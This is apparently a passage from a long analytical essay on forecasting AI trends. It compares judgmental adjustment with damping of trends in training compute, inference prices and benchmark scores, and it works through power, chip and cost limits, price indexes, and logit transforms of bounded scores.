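A forecaster who knows why growth must slow can adjust a trend using judgment instead of damping it with a formula. Company records suggest that such adjustments help most when they are large and downward. Researchers have adjusted AI compute trends for cost, chips and electricity since 2018. The first researchers to do so were right that the trend of the time could not last, but it ended years before it would have reached the limits they identified.

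### When changing a forecast helps

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software forecast each product's sales, and planners could then change the figure, for example because of a coming promotion. In three of the companies, these changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and went in the wrong direction more often, which suggests a general bias towards optimism.

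*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, shows how often planners chose the right direction. A change counts as small if it was smaller than the median.

| Companies | Small, upward | Large, upward | Small, downward | Large, downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers | 55% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| One retailer | 36% | 61% | 77% | 82% |

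The manufacturers' downward changes cut the average error from 47% to 27%. Their upward changes raised the average error from 29% to 40% but lowered the median error from 20% to 18%, so a few very bad changes caused most of the increase in the average. The retailer's staff often confused expected demand with the amount to stock, which probably explains much of their bias.

When planners adjusted a forecast against the latest movement in sales, which amounts to damping, accuracy changed little. Adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement reduced the median error by 6 percentage points after a rise and by 12 after a fall. Fildes and colleagues suspect that the events that prompted these adjustments had already begun to affect sales.

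In some experiments, people changed forecasts without having any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in noise. Some kept doing so even when the screen showed that it was costing them money. Changes based on a known event were likely to improve the forecast if the information about the event was reliable and noise didn't hide its effect.

The company forecasts were made only one week or one month ahead, so they can't show how well anyone can adjust a forecast of compute in 2030. But past compute data doesn't reflect an electricity shortage that no developer has yet run into, so a forecaster who can measure that shortage has the kind of extra information that made adjustments useful in the experiments.

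### Cost limits on the 2018 trend

Soon after OpenAI published its 2018 trend in AI compute, Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that if compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit must have contributed less to progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. He expected progress to slow fairly soon without major changes. Growth in compute did slow, but he gave no figure or date that a forecaster could have used.

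In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government, he assumed a limit of $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, companies would reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6, though specialised chips could add another 3 to 4 years.

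The time left before a trend reaches a limit is:

years left = ln(limit ÷ current value) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Because the date depends on the logarithm of the limit, a large error in the limit has a modest effect on the date. OpenAI had pointed to the $1 trillion a year that the world spent on computer hardware as a sign that absolute limits were far away. That is 50 times Carey's limit for companies, but at the pace he assumed, costs would rise 50-fold in about two years.

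Carey stressed that his figures were upper bounds. On the trend line, a company would have reached $20 billion in early 2022 with a run of about 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4 in July 2025. So his limit was a poor guide to when the trend would break, but it was enough to cast doubt on the forecast Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a US House committee in 2018, that the trend would continue for five years on proven hardware alone.

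Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, also estimated the cost of continuing the compute trend, using Google's cloud prices. At constant prices, the largest training run on the trend line would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. They estimated that by December 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay that by one year.

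They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. It had already broken, as Lyzhov had shown a year earlier. The limits they identified didn't determine how fast costs would grow after the break, and the date when costs would reach a limit depends heavily on that rate. If the cost of the largest run rose 3.5-fold a year from the $4.6 million they considered likely for GPT-3, it would not reach $20 trillion, roughly US GDP at the time, until about 2032.

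Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. They thought the main obstacle to larger models was arguably the difficulty of passing data between thousands of chips without congestion. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Slowing towards the pace of hardware

In Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022), Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla supplied the missing growth rate by assuming that compute would keep doubling about every six months for a while and then gradually slow to roughly the pace of Moore's law, doubling about every 20 months. They updated Carey's cost calculation to get three possible dates for the slowdown, and gave 75% weight to 8 years away, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18 years.

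The share of the fast growth rate in their formula falls smoothly with time:

share of fast growth = e^(−t² ÷ (2R²))

Here t is the number of years since 2022 and R is the number of years from 2022 to the chosen date. With R = 8, the share is 93% after three years and 14% after sixteen. This method damps the trend towards a slower growth rate instead of towards zero, and it bases the rate of damping on a cost limit instead of on past breaks.

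Their median projection for 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 95% interval from 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4's estimated compute is six times the median and well above the interval. The projection was more accurate for the start of the year, if Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 was still the record then. The assumed slowdown explains little of the error, because it had hardly begun by 2025. Their interval for 2030 runs from 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29, and Grok 4 had already reached the bottom of it. The researchers called these figures projections of past trends, not predictions.

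A later forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts a similar slowdown at an earlier date. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, with yearly growth falling from fivefold to 1.5- to 1.7-fold. That is close to the Moore's law pace in the 2022 projection. The forecast will be easy to score, but not before the end of the decade.

### Epoch's four limits for 2030

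In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, or 10,000 times GPT-4's. Epoch assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that one company could use 10–40% of the available power or chips. It then estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

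| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million, counted in Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power is the tightest limit. Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 6 gigawatts.

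Epoch expected US data-centre capacity to grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have 8 GW, a little more than it needed. This result is sensitive to the growth rate because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year, only about 11 GW would be left for AI and 3 GW for the largest run. However, if runs grew fourfold a year, having half the necessary power would delay a run of a given size by only six months.

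For chips, Epoch's central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for one training run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The main constraints on supply were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data.

Data and latency leave more room for growth. Epoch estimated that the indexed web held 500 trillion words, expected it to grow by half by 2030, and thought that images, video and audio might triple the data available. Latency is the unavoidable delay in each training step. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount this makes training less efficient. Larger models also need more sequential steps, which eventually take longer than the time available.

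Epoch judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### What has changed since 2024

Epoch AI's later work mostly supports the same conclusion. *AI in 2030* again finds that growth can continue until 2030, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch projection from April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 9 GW and cost $200 billion. Carey had also used $200 billion, as the most the US government could spend on one experiment.

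A white paper by Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4–16 GW, according to Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* gives total US AI data-centre capacity as about 5 GW when it was written, less than the single run in the 2024 analysis would need.

But according to Epoch AI's research list, *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026 (3.3-fold growth a year). If that continues and chips keep becoming 1.28 times as efficient each year, the power of the largest site will grow about 2.6-fold a year. It would rise from just under 1 GW in November 2026 to 6 GW about two years later. Capacity at one site is still growing more slowly than frontier training compute, so developers can keep training compute growing fivefold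 a year only by training for longer, combining sites or using chips more efficiently.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory held back AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not. Epoch had named these two constraints in 2024. Despite them, the computing power of newly sold chips has kept growing.

Serving customers may now limit training more than the 2024 analysis allowed for. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. AI power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and serving users, but the 2024 analysis assumed a company could put 80% of its AI power into one training run. If the company could use only a third, the power available for the run would fall from 8 GW to about 3.3 GW. Efficiency gains have eased the shortage somewhat.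 Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* identifies another limit, the time it takes to build larger data centers. xAI built its Colossus site, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but Meta's much larger Hyperion site will take four to five years. Long lead times make it easier to predict when a slowdown will happen, because a developer without a site under construction can't suddenly catch up.

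Compute may also reach the limits before 2030. If it grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will pass 2 × 10^29 FLOP in spring 2029. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, another Epoch paper finds that training on current hardware becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because chips spend more time moving data than calculating. At the same growth rate, compute would reach that threshold in late 2027, though larger batches or better hardware could raise it. When Epoch AI updated its dashboard in November 2026, it still considered growth on course to continue through 2030, but no run with a published compute estimate has come close enough to these limits to test them.

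### Task length when compute slows

A limit on compute matters for other AI forecasts only if compute drives the other series. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which it does. Task length depends on training compute and on the quality of algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also use compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, then:

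future task-length growth = future compute growth × (past task-length growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means doublings per year, so if compute doubles half as often, task length also doubles half as often. The researchers estimated the ratio between the two growth rates from OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025. They then applied it to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

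In this scenario, AI agents reach a task length of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If they must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they require fall in the slow period. If task length doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months after it, a milestone three doublings into the slow period arrives 21 months late, and one nine doublings in arrives more than five years late.

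Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share algorithms. Task length rose with training compute along similar, roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales, and a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

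The model infers a causal link from two trends that both grew steadily, which is weak evidence because almost any two exponential series have a constant ratio of growth rates, whether or not one drives the other. METR's data show faster growth in task length since 2024, but estimates of frontier training compute show no matching acceleration. The model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up that research on their own. OpenAI's expected slowdown has not begun, so the forecast delay is still untested.

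### Counting a limit once

If a forecaster accepts 2 × 10^29 FLOP as the most that power will allow by mid-2030, growth from Grok 4 is limited to 400-fold over five years, instead of the 3,125-fold growth on the straight-line trend. Damping the straight-line trend with φ = 0.9 gives almost the same result, 377-fold. A forecaster who first lowers the trend to 400-fold because of power, and then damps it with φ = 0.9 because no growth lasts forever, gets only 83-fold.

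The second step counts the power shortage twice. A φ of 0.9 taken from past breaks already allows for trends ending for any reason, including shortages. The forecaster can still allow for other causes, such as a fall in investment, by using weaker damping. With φ = 0.97, the 400-fold forecast becomes about 240-fold. Fildes and colleagues saw a similar risk in the companies they studied, where planners didn't separate their sources of information and so could count one event twice or leave it out.

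Whitfill and colleagues' forecast already includes a slowdown, so damping its task-length trend as well would count the slowdown twice. Garfinkel gives a reason to expect slower growth but no numbers for calculating it, so damping is appropriate there. Epoch's power estimate can replace part of the damping because it specifies an amount and a date, and anyone can check its assumptions as data centres open.

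Even a well-measured limit can move when developers find a substitute. In 2022 Lohn and Musser wrote that chipmakers were quickly running out of gains from less precise arithmetic. Two years later, Epoch expected another doubling from it. Amazon bought a data-centre campus with a contract for up to 960 megawatts from the nuclear plant next door, partly to save on connecting to the grid. Two utilities tried to cap the supply at 300 megawatts. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, or train on text written by other models. New training methods can make up for less compute, as GPT-5 showed, so a limit on compute need not hold back capability to the same degree.

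A forecast can rely on a limit only until a substitute could arrive. Epoch AI estimated that developers could expand the power supply with gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to. On that estimate, a power limit in 2028 is hard to avoid, but one in 2032 depends on decisions that companies can still make.

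## Inference prices: which decline to extrapolate

Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. After three years, a price that falls 1.7-fold a year is about 5 times lower, while one that falls 50-fold a year is 125,000 times lower. The choice of estimate therefore matters far more than whether to damp it. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. The price of a given ability also tends to fall fastest when that ability is new, so extrapolating from its first year or two is a poor way to predict its later price.

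### Building a price series

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI tracked the lowest price for 21 combinations of benchmark and score, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of each price series. One combination is GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The lowest price for that score was $20 per million tokens in November 2022, then fell to $2, $0.75, $0.50, $0.13, $0.10 and, in October 2024, $0.07.

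That fall is about 19-fold per year if the period is counted as 23 months, or 22-fold using the exact dates. Epoch's fitted line falls only 16-fold per year because it starts near $10 instead of $20. Stanford HAI says the same fall took approximately 18 months, which would make it 43-fold per year.

Across all 21 combinations, Epoch's fitted prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The median is 50, or 200 when Epoch uses only data since January 2024. The fastest decline is based on four prices over seven months, and is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Prices for the six levels set by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models fall by a factor of 9 to 18 a year. All five series that begin in 2024 fall by a factor of more than 170 a year.

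Prices may have started to fall faster across the board in 2024, or every price may fall fastest in its first months. The newest series cover only those first months, so they are consistent with both explanations. Epoch says it is less clear that the fastest declines will persist.

The choice of benchmark also matters. In October 2024, the cheapest model at GPT-4's score cost $2.19 per million tokens on MMLU but only $0.13 on GPQA Diamond. Comparing named models can be just as misleading. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said prices fall about tenfold every 12 months and cited a 150-fold fall between GPT-4 and GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2025). In Epoch's data, GPT-4o was only 5 times cheaper than GPT-4, while the smaller GPT-4o mini was 144 times cheaper.

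### Price per token and price per task

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. The estimated annual factor is 5.3 for GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 for competition mathematics (5.3 to 26). For software engineering it is 4.7, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, and a factor below 1 would mean that the cost rose.

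Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates of decline are lower than Epoch's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models produce, they leave out the market's earliest years, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Epoch's data cast doubt on the second reason, because the median decline in those data is faster when the early years are left out. Gundlach and colleagues' results also depend on which scores they include. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest range of GPQA scores and by a factor of only 1.7 in the lowest.

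Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3 to 18 times a year. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. A company that always uses the best model can therefore face rising bills while every fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Redwood Research disputes that progress depends on this extra spending. It finds that the length of tasks agents can complete grows about as fast when their cost is capped at a set fraction of the human cost.

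The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can also fall. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025, and that GPT-5.2 matched that score with 5 million eight months later. The price per token doesn't reflect that saving, or the extra cost when a newer model reasons for longer.

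In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which counts tokens and tracks the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks. They estimate that the cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Emberson and Roodman warn against treating the figure as exact, because they have only three years of data and there are several reasonable ways to average them.

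In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline by following the whole market instead of its cheapest models. Zhu's hedonic index uses regression to estimate monthly changes in list prices for models of equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell about 40% (1.7-fold) a year. Half of the fall came in two months, when cheap new models entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

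Zhu's index counts every listing equally, regardless of use. A related index of 56 models with usage data from 2025 fell 7-fold in a year with equal weights and 22-fold when Zhu weighted the models by tokens sold. But averaging explains only part of the gap between Zhu's estimate and Epoch's. Among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025, even the lowest price per token fell only 2.3-fold a year.

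Zhu's estimated price trend for completed tasks changes direction depending on when the data starts. The price rises 36% a year in data starting in April 2025, more than doubles each year in data starting in September 2025, and falls 38% a year in data starting in March 2026. All three intervals include zero, and the paper's November revision withdraws the per-task result reported in the August version. The token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. Zhu says the series can't be used to test the price decline that Emberson and Roodman report.

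*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks prices by market tier, and the models in each tier improve over time. Prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | What the price covers | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2021–25 | Benchmark score | Tokens, cheapest model | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Emberson and Roodman, 2023–26 | Benchmark score | Answers, cheapest route | 13 times |
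| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–25 | Benchmark score | A full benchmark run | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu, 2025–26 | Estimated capability | Tokens, all listed models | 1.7 times |
| Du, 2020–26 | Market tier | Tokens | 1.6 to 1.9 times |

Someone budgeting for a task that today's models already do well needs one of the middle two rows. Someone who will keep upgrading within the same tier needs the last row and a forecast of token use.

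### Margins and subsidies

A price can fall because serving a model gets cheaper or because the seller accepts less profit. Gundlach and colleagues separate the two with open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year for all models and 4.6 for open ones, and the ratio of the two, 1.15, is a rough measure of shrinking margins. Cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms. On competition mathematics, the same ratio is 2.5 instead of 1.15, so the contribution of margins is very uncertain.

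The figure for algorithms is uncertain too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI might speed up its own development, uses the 3.2 estimate with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Compounded over five years, those bounds give gains of 9-fold and 14,000-fold. The paper gives the estimate half the weight in an average with three other measures of efficiency.

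A profit margin can disappear only once. Suppose a new model sells for five times what it costs to run, the cost falls fourfold a year, and competition removes the margin in the first year. The price then falls 20-fold in the first year and fourfold in each later year, or 320-fold over three years. Extrapolating the first year's rate would predict an 8,000-fold fall, and the forecast price would be 25 times too low.

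Competition cut prices sharply in this market. *Prices Tumble* reports that OpenAI cut its prices per token by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024, under pressure from rivals and open models. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

Companies may also sell below cost to win customers. Those prices could later rise, but a series of record lows would not show the increase. Gundlach and colleagues excluded prices of zero, treating them as promotions, but they also left out increases caused by cheap hosts no longer offering an old model. Zhu notes that large customers' discounts are mostly secret, so actual prices may have fallen faster or more slowly than list prices.

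### A hindcast from December 2023

Epoch's published prices allow a ten-month test of the three forecasting approaches, from a forecast origin of 1 December 2023 to a target date of 3 October 2024. The straight-line forecast uses every record-low price up to the origin, and the recent-window forecast uses only those from 2023. The damped forecast keeps 90% of the straight line's decline. All three start from the lowest price at the origin.

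| Level on MMLU | Price at origin | Outcome | Straight line | φ = 0.9 | Recent window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $0.20 | $0.07 | $0.017 (4.2 times too low) | $0.021 (3.3 times too low) | $0.015 (4.8 times too low) |
| GPT-3.5 | $0.75 | $0.07 | $0.055 (1.3 times too low) | $0.071 (about right) | $0.22 (3.1 times too high) |
| GPT-4 | $15 | $2.19 | $4.58 (2.1 times too high) | $5.16 (2.4 times too high) | $4.58 (2.1 times too high) |

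The average log error is 0.35 for the straight line, 0.30 for the damped forecast and 0.50 for the recent window. I give almost no weight to damping's narrow lead, because the three series have only five, three and two prices before the origin, and two of the outcomes are the price of the same model. The recent-window forecast did badly at the GPT-3.5 level because it dropped the initial $20 price, which changed the estimated decline from a factor of 22 a year to a factor of 4.

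Defining the GPT-4 level by GPQA Diamond instead of MMLU doesn't change the record before the forecast origin, so the forecasts stay the same. But the outcome becomes $0.13, which makes the straight-line forecast 35 times too high instead of 2.1 times. Switching among the three methods changes the error far less.

A ten-month test can't show how the methods compare over three to five years. Epoch's table ends in February 2025, so a longer test would need current prices for the same score levels. A test of price per task would also need each model's token use, measured when the model went on sale. Gundlach and colleagues' data cover only 19 months, too few to fit a trend and then check a long forecast.

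### How a capability level ages

The price forecasts for the GPT-3 level were too low partly because sellers had moved on to stronger models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, but by October 2024 the cheapest model in Epoch's data that reached this score got 75%. The same model was also the cheapest at the GPT-3.5 level. The data contained no weaker model at a lower price, so the two price series had merged.

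Emberson and Roodman measured this slowdown across their five benchmarks. The cost of a given level of performance falls about 66% a quarter when that level is new and 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At these rates, the cost would fall by factors of 75 and 4.7 a year. The slowdown is pronounced in three of the five benchmarks. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first seller can charge extra until competitors catch up.

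If the rate of decline shrinks by a constant proportion each year, those two rates imply a φ of about 0.6 a year, much stronger damping than 0.9. A new ability would then become a few hundred times cheaper over its first two years, compared with 5,600 times if the initial rate held. The GPT-3 level was already two years old at the hindcast's origin. A decline of 32% a quarter from that point gives 5.5 cents, too low by a factor of only 1.3, but nobody knew that rate in 2023.

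This φ applies to one level of ability as it ages. Each new record level starts its own steep price decline, so the average decline across levels can stay near 13-fold a year even though the decline at each level slows. A forecaster with only a few months of prices for a new level would do better to assume that prices will fall as they did for older levels than to extrapolate from those months alone.

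Energy costs also eventually limit the decline. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on model size. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million output tokens costs between 0.8 and 16 cents. Even at the bottom of that range, a model priced at 7 cents per million tokens could become at most about nine times cheaper before its price no longer covered electricity. At the 16-fold annual decline fitted for GPT-3.5-level performance, this would take about nine months. The comparison is rough, because the 7 cents averages input and output tokens, and sellers must also pay for chips.

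The price floor falls as chips and models become more efficient, so a forecaster should damp the rate of decline towards the pace of those improvements instead of towards zero. That pace may also slow. The venture-capital firm a16z doubted that some sources of savings, such as quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely), would keep reducing costs.

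## Benchmark results: bounded scores and combined indexes

Unlike a price, which can halve many times, a benchmark score soon approaches its maximum. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. A straight line through such scores eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by transforming the scores, but the resulting forecast is reliable only once models solve a fair share of the questions. For longer forecasts, they can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has no maximum. A straight-line forecast from GPT-5's ECI score came within about a point of the best model's score 13 months later.

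### Forecasting a score with a maximum

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Tier 4 scores of about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The companies released these models on 23 April and 9 June 2026. A straight line through the two scores reaches 112% by 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

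The logit transformation replaces a score with the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which has no maximum:

logit = ln(score ÷ (100% − score))

A score of 75% has a logit of ln(75 ÷ 25) = 1.10, and 88% has a logit of ln(88 ÷ 12) = 1.99. The logit rose by 0.89 in 47 days. At the same pace, it would rise by another 1.64 in the 86 days to 3 September, reaching 3.63. Converting back gives a score of 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−3.63)), or 97.4%.

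Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 of the 43 problems. The logit line did well here, but the result doesn't help us decide whether to damp it, because damping with φ = 0.9 a year gives 97.0%, which also rounds to 42 problems.

When the logit of a score rises steadily, the score itself seems to rise slowly, then suddenly, then stop. If the logit rises by 2 in each period, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who extended the raw percentages in a straight line would forecast 22% instead of 50% after the first step, and 126% instead of 98% after the third.

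This method uses a logistic curve, like the one that put a ceiling on task length too early. The curve is safer here because the ceiling comes from the scoring rules instead of the data. That ceiling can still be wrong, since Ho and colleagues point out that errors in some benchmarks' questions or answer keys limit the score a model can reach.

Suppose the best score rises from 50% to 70% in six months. With a ceiling of 100%, the logit line gives 84% after another six months and 93% after a year. If faulty questions lower the real ceiling to 90%, the forecasts are 82% and 87%. Assuming a 100% ceiling would then make the forecasts about 3 and 6 points too high, and the error could never exceed 10 points.

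Guessing also raises the lowest likely score, to about 25% on a test with four options per question. A forecaster can allow for both limits:

adjusted logit = ln((score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − score))

In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some of the rise from 5% to 97.6% may therefore come from these corrections rather than from improvements in the models.

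### Forecasts from the first results

A forecaster in July 2025 had much less evidence. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best Tier 4 score at launch at about 5%, or two or three problems out of 50. A model that solves two problems out of 50 could plausibly solve anywhere from 1% to 14% of a much larger set of similar problems. That range spans about 2.8 logits.

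A forecaster also can't calculate a growth rate from one score, and has to use a rate from other tests. Those rates can differ a lot. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for each point a model gains on the ECI, its expected logit rises by 0.21 on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, and by 0.08 on the coding test WeirdML. If the best ECI score rises 15 points a year, the expected logit rises by about 3.2 a year on ARC-AGI and 1.2 on WeirdML.

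The table applies these two rates to FrontierMath Tier 4 and to ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, scored the best AI model at 0.5% for the test's launch in March 2026. The September result comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

| Forecast for 3 September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-3 |
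|---|---|---|
| First score | 5% | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI rate, straight line | 68% | 2% |
| ARC-AGI rate, φ = 0.9 | 58% | 2% |
| WeirdML rate, straight line | 18% | 0.9% |
| WeirdML rate, φ = 0.9 | 15% | 0.8% |
| Outcome | 97.6% | 62.7% |

Every forecast is too low, even though the borrowed rates come partly from later data. For FrontierMath, the choice of rate changes the straight-line forecast by 50 points, while damping changes it by at most 10. For ARC-AGI-3, none of the forecasts is close to the actual result. Damping makes each forecast slightly worse, but this is not evidence for undamped trends, because the straight-line forecasts were almost as far off.

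A second score near zero would not have helped much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in early 2026. A forecaster who took its score as 10% and extended a line from the 5% of July 2025 would have forecast 17% for September in raw percentages, 16% with damping and 23% in logits. This is an illustration rather than a full hindcast, because another company's model may already have scored higher than Opus 4.5.

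It is hard to tell from a very low score how far a model is from success. At ARC-AGI's rate, a model that scores 0.5% needs another 25 ECI points to reach 50%, which would take about 20 months at 15 points a year. At WeirdML's rate, it needs 66 points, which would take more than four years. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model passed 50% in less than six months.

The way a model is run can affect its score as much as the choice of model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and this is the score to compare with March's 0.5%. With a different harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cites only the higher score. The two September scores are 6.4 logits apart, more than the rise of 5.8 logits from March's score to the 62.7%. But logits exaggerate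 differences near the ends of the scale, where 99% and 99.9% are 2.3 logits apart. A forecaster who drew a trend from March's 0.5% to September's 99.9% would count the change of harness as progress.

### How long a benchmark lasts

A benchmark lasts longer when its questions vary more in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models soon go from solving few of them to solving most. On ARC-AGI, models have to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%, which takes about 11 months at 15 points a year. On WeirdML, they have to gain about 35 points, which takes more than two years at the same rate.

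Once the best models score near the middle of a benchmark's scale, a forecaster can give a useful range of dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, reports that the model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. The best score would reach 90% about ten months later at ARC-AGI's rate of improvement, or just over two years later at WeirdML's. The range will narrow as new results show how fast scores on the Remote Labor Index itself are rising.

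A benchmark stops being useful for forecasting well before the best score reaches 100%. At 98%, one correct answer more or less can change the logit a lot. Epoch AI notes that models of widely different ability get similar scores near either end of the scale. It therefore includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for the range of each test.

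### Joining tests into one scale

The ECI extends past the life of any single benchmark by using models that have taken several tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The method comes from item response theory, which educators developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It assumes that:

expected score = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

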